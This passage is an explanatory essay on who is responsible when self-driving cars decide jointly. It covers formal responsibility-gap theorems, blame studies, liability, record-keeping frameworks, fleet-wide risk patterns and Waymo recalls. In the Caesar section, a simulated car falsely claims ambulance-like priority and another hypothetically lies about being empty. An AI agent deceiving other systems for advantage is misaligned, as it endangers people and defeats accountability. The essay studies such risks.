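Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count only harmful outcomes and conclude that many non-trivial procedures have neither a gap nor diffusion. But one of their main examples still has a sole decider. A woman and two men enter a dance competition that requires one man and one woman in the same colour, and each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.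 She can also always choose a colour that neither man chose, so she can guarantee either result.

The theorem fails when there are three possible outcomes, because one agent may be able to prevent each outcome without being able to guarantee any of them. The two cars' decision can have more than two outcomes, so the theorem applies only to a yes-or-no question about those outcomes, such as whether the pedestrians die.

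Cars also lack complete information when radio messages get lost. Naumov and Tao compare this to drawing straws. One of the straws Bob can pick would win, but he isn't responsible for losing, because he doesn't know which. When information is incomplete, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it also knew how to prevent it. There is still no responsibility gap if a sole decider knows how to reach either result. Ruling out a gap requires at least that somebody, at some point, can guarantee either result and knows how to guarantee one of them.

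### Avoiding diffusion

Diffusion of responsibility is less alarming than a responsibility gap because at least somebody is responsible. But it lets the developers and owners of each of the two cars blame the other car, which Naumov and Tao (2025) call a "circle of blame" in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*.

Their second theorem concerns procedures in which agents take turns and know all earlier moves. If such a procedure never produces diffusion, it must have a sole decider on every course of events. With only two agents, one of them must be the sole decider from the start.

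The reverse is not true. Even when one agent is the sole decider, others can share the responsibility, as American lawmaking shows. Congress can pass a bill, the president can veto it, and Congress can override the veto. If we treat Congress as a single agent, it is the sole decider, because it can make the bill law or block it whatever the president does. But if the president vetoes the bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's defeat, since either could have made it law.

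For yes-or-no decisions made in turns, the two theorems together mean that a procedure without diffusion also has no gap. Suppose neither of the two cars may swerve, and car A must commit before car B moves. If car B makes the same choice as car A, the pedestrians die, and if it makes the opposite choice, the cars crash. Because it chooses second, car B controls the outcome completely and is solely responsible for it.

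If both cars may swerve, both remain responsible even when they take turns, because each could still have saved the pedestrians. Jiang and Naumov point out that no order of moves can remove diffusion of responsibility that already exists when everyone moves at once. Taking turns also does not always close a responsibility gap, where no one is responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, the governor can do nothing, and the board could not have saved the prisoner alone because the governor might have refused.

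### What a lead car would mean

On the road, a sole decider could be a lead car that chooses the manoeuvre for both cars, or a roadside computer that commands them. The middle car in the three-car example was nearly a sole decider, since the other two had nothing left to decide. Jiang and Naumov (2025) note in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that traffic law similarly uses "give way" signs and priority rules to settle who must decide first.

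A lead car would need much more power than a driver with right of way. To count as the sole decider, it must be able to guarantee either result, so the other car must obey even an order to crash. If the other car may refuse orders that would kill its passengers, the lead car cannot guarantee a head-on collision. German law already requires driverless cars to refuse a remote supervisor's order that would endanger anyone. A legislator who wanted lead cars would have to relax such protections or accept that responsibility will sometimes be unclear.

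Both cars must also know which one leads. They could follow a fixed rule, such as that the first car to detect the danger leads. But if a message got lost, both might try to lead, or neither. A central computer would avoid this problem, but only at the few junctions that had one. Whoever ran the computer, perhaps a city, would then be responsible for deaths in cars it did not build.

Concentrating the decision in one place does not make it legitimate. A passenger might die because another company's car gave an order under a rule she never accepted. If a legislature prescribed the rule in detail, the lead car would be the sole decider in the mathematical sense, but the legislature would have made the more important decision.

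Jiang and Naumov's idea of second-order responsibility helps when nobody is responsible for the outcome itself. In their example, two factories beside a river each have enough waste to kill all the fish. Factory A decides first and dumps its waste. It is not responsible for the dead fish, because factory B might have killed them anyway. Factory B is not responsible either, because it could no longer save them. But if factory A had held back, factory B would have been responsible for any deaths. Factory A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the dead fish. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at one of the first *n* levels of responsibility.

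By the same reasoning, a regulator that could have required a lead car but did not would be responsible for leaving nobody accountable for what happened to the pedestrians. This conclusion seems more useful than saying nobody is responsible at all, because a regulator can change the rule before the next crash.

### Whether software can be responsible

These results treat cars as agents, but a car cannot feel guilt or understand a reproach. Philosophers also use "responsibility gap" for this separate problem. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we cannot fairly hold the makers and operators of learning machines responsible for what the machines do, because they cannot predict it, and that the machines are not responsible either. In 2021 Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates such a gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of agent.

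Matthias's argument is strongest when a machine does something nobody foresaw. It is weaker for the two cars. Their makers could predict that cars would face emergencies, though not this particular one, and they decided whether the cars were allowed to sacrifice their passengers. Similarly, Uber's designers chose the one-second delay before braking, though they did not foresee Elaine Herzberg's crossing.

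Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If one company programmed both cars, it is a single agent that could have guaranteed either outcome, so neither diffusion of responsibility nor a gap remains. Both problems reappear if the cars were programmed by different companies.

*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over whether software agents should themselves be accountable. Opponents fear that developers would use the agents as scapegoats. Supporters reply that machines that learn from experience may behave in ways no developer could have predicted. Under one proposal, an autonomous train would pay for its own insurance out of its earnings, so that injured passengers could sue the train. This could compensate passengers,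 but it is hard to see how suing the train would improve anyone's conduct unless its owners also lost money.

### Whether two cars can be one agent

Another way to close the gap is to hold the pair responsible. The usual definition assigns responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. If neither car may swerve, that group consists of both cars, because together they could have arranged a head-on crash. Jiang and Naumov object that this spreads responsibility over the members again and so restores the circle of blame.

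It would not do so if the group were an agent in its own right. The philosopher Christian List argues that organisations such as companies can be agents with their own goals and beliefs, and he sees a parallel with artificial intelligence. He tentatively accepts that some organisations and AI systems could be morally responsible. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or somebody has accepted liability for them.

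Two cars that exchange messages for half a second are a poor candidate for a group agent, because the pair has no lasting aims, no money to pay damages and no future in which to do better. A company with a fleet has all three. Joint responsibility is therefore more convincing when both cars belong to the same fleet, but then it is simpler to hold the company responsible.

### Degrees of responsibility

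The test based on prevention counts only certain prevention, so a car that could have saved the pedestrians with 99% probability is no more responsible than one that had no way to save them. Jiang and Naumov mention work on committee decisions in which other researchers call people responsible if they did not take the most effective action available. Under that definition, if car A expects car B to go straight with 90% probability, going left gives the pedestrians a 90% chance of survival, and car A would be responsible if it went straight instead. If car A considers both of car B's moves equally likely, neither of its own moves is more effective, and the responsibility gap returns.

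George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, propose a measure with degrees. They work out all the accelerations that a road user could choose over the next moments without a collision. They then compare how large this set is after another road user's actual move, *V*, with how large it would have been if the other had moved as expected, *V*₀:

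causal responsibility = (*V*₀ − *V*) / *V*₀

George and colleagues limit the score to between −1 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cyclist would have 200 units of safe options if a car kept its lane. If the car cuts in and leaves only 50, its score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the car left the cyclist no way to avoid a collision. If the car moves over and increases the options to 240, its score is −0.2, which they call courteous.

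The measure can rank two cars that both contributed to a crash, and a planner could use it beforehand to avoid leaving people too little room to move. But its scores depend heavily on which move counts as expected. George and colleagues' simplest choice is that each road user keeps the same speed and direction. A road user who makes the expected move always scores 0, so two cars that drove straight at the pedestrians without changing speed would both score 0. Braking might be a better choice of expected move, but then somebody has to decide how cars should be required to act around people in the road. The score also measures only causal influence, so a court would still have to decide how much blame goes with a score of 0.75.

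### How people share out blame

In ordinary life, people assign blame without any of these definitions. Awad and Levine (2020), working with the Moral Machine researchers, tested how people do this when two drivers make mistakes. The drivers shared control of one car, with one driving and the other standing by to correct errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about two self-driving cars.

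In the first study, 786 Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian and rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. In one scenario, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine. In the other scenario, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings when both drivers failed.

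| Main driver | Standby driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Machines received less blame when they shared the failure with a human than when both drivers were machines, although they behaved the same way in both cases. The prevention test does not explain this difference. The difference also suggests that two driverless cars might get no such reduction in blame, since there would be no human to take it.

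A second study found the same pattern, and also found that people gave about 30 points to the occupant of a fully automated car, who had no part in the driving. A Delft University of Technology study, described in IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*, found that people blame the human driver most even when that driver could not reasonably have prevented the crash. The public can therefore blame someone who would not be responsible under the prevention test.

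The strength of the bias against humans varies across studies. In Awad and Levine's first two studies, a human who shared a failure with a machine received about 17 points more than the machine. In the third, where the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the difference was under 4 points. It was about 11 points in the fourth study and under 3 in the fifth, the largest, with 2,000 participants. The third study is closest to the two-car example because both involve a choice between victims, so there is little reason to expect a strong bias in that example.

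Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient towards the makers of cars that share control with a human, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the human operator, which fits their concern.

### Paying without blame

Strict liability would avoid many of these questions, because operators would have to pay for the harm their cars cause even if nobody was at fault. The pedestrians' families would receive compensation whether both cars could have prevented the deaths or neither could, so a responsibility gap would not hurt them financially.

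But strict liability does not determine how two operators should divide the damages, and the division affects safety. Suppose a software change costs $15 million and would prevent deaths for which the operators would otherwise pay $20 million. If they split the damages equally, a company that makes the change alone saves only $10 million and loses $5 million overall, so it has no financial reason to make the change, even though the change is worthwhile. If the lead car's operator had to pay all the damages, it would have a reason to make the change, but the operators of the cars behind it would have less reason to improve theirs.

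Paying money also does not explain why somebody died. After the Cruise crash, regulators objected most to what the company had failed to tell them. When two cars decide jointly, explaining a death requires records from both.

### Tracing a joint decision

Frasheri and colleagues designed a framework for producing such records. They named it Caesar, after the Roman leader whose killing by a group of senators raised the question of who among them was accountable. Each car handles a request from another car in three layers. The first checks the request against the car's ethical rules and role, and the second against its settings for safety, security and privacy. The third estimates how far to trust the sender, based partly on earlier dealings. The car then accepts or refuses the request, and it can store the result from each layer.

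After a crash, investigators could break the joint decision down into each car's decision, and each of those into the three layers. They might find that car B agreed to a head-on crash because car A had falsely reported being empty. Frasheri and colleagues recommend digital signatures on messages, an idea from earlier work, so that owners could not later deny what their car had sent. Such records take up storage and computing time, and they reduce privacy.

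To illustrate the framework, the researchers simulated five cars at a junction with a traffic light. Each car announced whether it had priority, as an ambulance would, and the light turned green for any car that claimed it. They ran 800 simulations of each of four cases: with a real priority car, with a car that falsely claimed priority, with both, and with neither. The car that falsely claimed priority reached its destination faster and delayed the others, including the real priority car. This supports the earlier concern that manufacturers could overstate their cars' importance in radio messages.

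The simulation measured only travel times. Frasheri and colleagues argue that cars could detect another car's lies by comparing its announcements on different occasions, but they did not test this or any other way of tracing responsibility. If a car lied only once, in a fatal emergency, there would be no earlier announcements to compare.

Caesar also does not specify how cars should settle a conflict between their ethical rules. Good records could show what information each car had and what it proposed and refused, which would help most when responsibility is spread out and each company blames the other. But records could not fix a gap in responsibility that the rules created. If both cars were forbidden to swerve, a complete record would confirm that neither could have guaranteed the pedestrians' survival, and investigators would have to ask who wrote the rules.

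## One rule in every car: patterns of harm across a fleet

Cars must meet and exchange messages to decide jointly, but cars that run the same code can produce a collective result without ever meeting. Each car decides alone, but all do the same thing in similar situations, so the same kinds of people bear the risk each time.

Liu (2018) argues in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* that trolley cases hide this effect because each involves only one crash. Liu borrows an example from Patrick Lin in which a car must hit either a young girl or an elderly woman. A driver who swerved towards the woman could give reasons that many people would accept, but a rule that sent every car towards the older person would be systematic discrimination.

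Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 crashes a year force a choice between killing a child and killing an elderly person, and that 60% of human drivers would spare the child. The crashes would kill 600 elderly people and 400 children. If engineers programmed every car to follow the majority, 1,000 elderly people would die and no children. The total is the same, but the preference of 60% of drivers would decide every case.

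Cars can come to behave alike because a developer copies one program into every vehicle, or because separate learning systems converge when they have similar goals and constraints. Liu thinks bias in hand-written code may be easier to correct than learned bias. If several companies' systems each learned to pass cyclists closely because it saves time, no engineer would have written that rule, and one company could not remove it from the roads by fixing its own cars.

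In a commentary for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technologies, the philosopher John Danaher notes that Liu's argument depends on human drivers varying enough to avoid such patterns. That is plausible but hard to verify. Manufacturers might also choose different rules, although Danaher expects less variety among them than among drivers. He mentions another remedy, which is to have cars switch randomly between moral rules. If each car tossed a coin in the example, about 500 people of each age would die. But randomisation would not remove a bias that all the rules shared, such as putting passengers first.

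Liu thinks that bias is likely. A manufacturer wants to please its customers and passengers want to survive, whereas the person at the switch in the original trolley problem gains nothing from either outcome.

### The immunity device

To show where such preferences could lead, Liu imagines an "immunity device", a transmitter that identifies its bearer to self-driving cars. A car about to hit the bearer turns away, even if that endangers somebody else. A society might first give the devices to a few people it especially wanted to protect, such as leading scientists.

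In an invented example, a country has 10 million people and 1,000 crashes a year in which a car must kill one of two randomly placed pedestrians. If only one of them has a device, the car hits the other; otherwise, it chooses at random. The table gives each person's yearly risk of death in these crashes, in millionths.

| Share of people with a device | Risk with a device | Risk without one | Deaths a year |
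|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 90 | 190 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 100 | – | 1,000 |

The device saves no lives overall. It makes the first buyers much safer and slightly raises the risk for each of the many people without one. As more people buy devices, going without becomes more dangerous, which gives everyone else a reason to buy. Once everybody has one, they all face their original risk again.

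Liu expects that the devices would therefore need ranks, and that cars would spare the person with the higher rank. Companies could sell high ranks or offer them through loyalty schemes, and insurers could market them. A government could raise people's ranks for good behaviour and lower them as punishment. A car might end up aiming for the lowest-ranked person within reach.

Liu means this as a warning, not a proposal. Danaher is uncomfortable with the device because someone who buys immunity pays for the car to hit another person instead, whereas buying better health insurance does not necessarily make anyone else sicker. A transmitter that only made people easier to detect would be less objectionable, since braking earlier for one pedestrian need not endanger another.

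Germany's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics would probably rule out ranks based on social status. It is less clear that a transmitter anyone could buy would count as a personal characteristic.

### A lorry, a car and a cyclist

A fleet can give some people a lasting advantage even if it ranks no one and none of its cars ever faces an unavoidable-crash dilemma. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) start from the promise that self-driving cars will save lives. They point out that a car designed only to avoid crashes has no basis for choosing when every path is likely to kill someone. The bull bar in their title is a metal frame that protects the front of a vehicle but can make a collision worse for a pedestrian.

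*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), which the same researchers wrote with Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, explains the "statistical trolley problem" using a self-driving car in the middle lane between a lorry and a cyclist. If the car moves away from the lorry, its passengers are slightly safer and the cyclist is in slightly more danger. Nobody is likely to die on any one trip, but over millions of miles these small changes in risk determine how many passengers and how many cyclists die.

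Suppose, with invented figures, that moving 20 centimetres towards the cyclist lowers the passenger's risk of death by one in a billion per pass and raises the cyclist's by 1.5 in a billion. Someone who drove this way 500 times a year for 50 years would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of causing one extra cyclist death. If self-driving cars made 10 billion such passes a year, the same shift would save 10 passengers and kill 15 cyclists a year on average.

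Today's fleets are much too small for a shift of that size to cause many deaths. At Waymo's February 2026 rate of 400,000 rides a week, with two such passes per ride, the setting would kill one extra cyclist about every 16 years. But if most cars eventually drove themselves, engineers could easily set a distance that caused extra deaths every year without thinking of it as a moral choice.

Total deaths may not reveal the difference. Awad and colleagues compare two imaginary programs with conventional cars:

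| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs reduce deaths by 80%. Program A reduces passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%. Program B saves nearly every passenger but only one cyclist in twenty. Awad and colleagues leave open which program is better, and accept that answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas do not settle the question.

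Krügel and Uhl asked the German public a version of this question in the survey that found people willing to accept some risk for others. Of 4,104 participants, 1,807 passed two comprehension questions and entered the study. Each saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could place it in any of 99 positions. The middle position made a collision least likely, and participants were told to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved.

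On average, participants placed the self-driving car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, and did so to about the same degree whether or not they imagined riding in the self-driving car. They left a lone cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference was only marginally significant. They placed the self-driving car closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the car on the other side rose.

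Giving more room to a car with five people in it seems reasonable in a single scene. But if every self-driving car followed this rule, it would repeatedly shift risk on to cyclists, who usually ride alone. This is Liu's concern about decisions that are each defensible but have bad cumulative results.

### Why a court may see nothing wrong

Liu doubts that anti-discrimination law would recognise such a pattern. In *Memphis v. Greene* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that even a clearly unequal effect did not establish discriminatory intent. Software has no intentions, and its developers could say they only wanted to reduce total harm. These laws also do not usually protect characteristics such as travelling by bicycle or being unable to afford a self-driving car.

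Claims about individual crashes face a different problem, which is proving what caused each death. Suppose that 45 cyclists would have died under the old lane position and 60 die under the new one. Nobody can tell which 15 deaths the change caused, so each family can show only a 25% chance that it caused their relative's death. Civil courts usually require more than 50%. Every family could therefore lose, even if statisticians were certain that the change had caused 15 deaths.

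Families may not be able to examine the setting. Liu cites a 2016 Wisconsin case in which a man received a six-year prison sentence based partly on a risk score. He could not inspect how the program calculated the score because the method was a trade secret.

Safety regulators are better placed to address patterns of harm, because they can treat a fault in a program as a defect in every car that runs it. Several such faults have already affected whole fleets, though these were mistakes rather than deliberate choices about how to divide risk.

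### Fifteen hundred stalled cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes or at junctions where the traffic lights were out. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

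According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. On the day of a power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

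Asking a remote worker for help is a sensible rule for one car, but it can cause long delays when many cars ask at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two questions a minute, so together they can answer 40. If cars normally ask 15 questions a minute, no car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 70, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one in the queue will wait 15 minutes. These figures are invented, and Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has for each car.

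The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam requires moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Human drivers would also have caused jams in the dark, but they would not all have waited for answers from the same small group of people.

### One developer and one update

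Defenders of uniform software can reply that it makes faults easier to correct. A fine or a lesson after a human driver's mistake changes at most that driver's behaviour, whereas one update can correct every car in a fleet. Investigators also know which company wrote the software, so they do not have to divide responsibility between companies, as they do after a joint decision.

Waymo's recall over school buses gives this reply some support. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly classified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while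 children might still have been crossing.

All 3,067 cars with the software had the defect. The first known incident occurred on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company knew of 12 police citations but no collisions. It updated every car between 5 and 17 November, faster than any licensing authority could retrain that many human drivers.

But an update had also spread the defect to every car, and the correction was incomplete. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did no better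 that morning. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman concludes that the recall did not fully solve the problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March.

Fleet-wide recalls have become fairly common. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023, after a robotaxi dragged a woman in a crash, to change how the cars behaved after a collision. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars that could fail to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways. All of them had the fault, according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) reports that this was the company's fourth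 recall in 28 months.

A similar problem arose in November, when California barred Waymo from its freeways and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then issued another recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 cases. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the company had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Central control therefore helps even before engineers can correct a fault, because a company can withdraw every car from the roads where the fault matters.

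All these faults were visible. Passing a school bus is an offence, many buses carry cameras that record it, and a stalled car blocks the street. A lane position that slightly favours passengers breaks no law, so it produces no citations. Somebody would have to look for it before the company could correct it in every car.

### Measuring who gets hurt

A program like B looks as good as A if regulators count only total deaths, but injury figures for each type of road user would show the difference. Waymo voluntarily publishes some of these figures, and it reports a larger reduction for pedestrians than for cyclists or motorcyclists. This does not show that the software favours pedestrians, since some collisions with bicycles and motorcycles may be harder for a car to avoid.

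An auditor would need to know how often the cars met each kind of road user, who caused each crash and which software version was running to interpret such differences. Separate figures for children, older people and wheelchair users could reveal differences that the broad categories hide. But the auditor would need many years of data for small groups, and a company might replace its software several times before a pattern emerged.

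Auditors could find a bias much sooner by measuring how cars drive. Suppose the distance a fleet leaves when passing cyclists typically varies by 30 centimetres either side of its average. After 900 passes, an auditor would know the average to within about 2 centimetres. A 20-centimetre shift would be obvious, although the shift might cause only one death in hundreds of millions of passes. The auditor could also simulate the same scene with a lorry, a cyclist or a child beside the car and compare the paths the car took. Geisslinger and colleagues compared risks by type of road user in this way when they tested their planner.

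No regulator appears to require such an audit, or to make operators publish how their fleets divide risk. The crash reports that American operators file often identify a pedestrian or cyclist, so researchers can count those injuries, but the reports leave out the many times a car passed someone safely. Germany's stored data on near misses could support an audit, but someone would still have to analyse and publish it.

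Regulators have had trouble getting even simpler information. At a California Public Utilities Commission conference in January 2026, Waymo did not say how many cars had stalled in the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic. The January conference was part of the commission's work on new rules for driverless passenger services (CPUC's *Prehearing Conference*, 2026), so California could still require such disclosures as a condition of operating.

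Australia's National Transport Commission left ethics out of a consultation on safety rules for self-driving vehicles. It suggested that requiring companies to include ethical criteria in their statements of compliance would not make the vehicles safer. Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles submission* argues that ethics and safety are inseparable. Programs A and B support that argument, because a regulator that looked only at total deaths would approve both without asking why nearly all of B's victims were cyclists.
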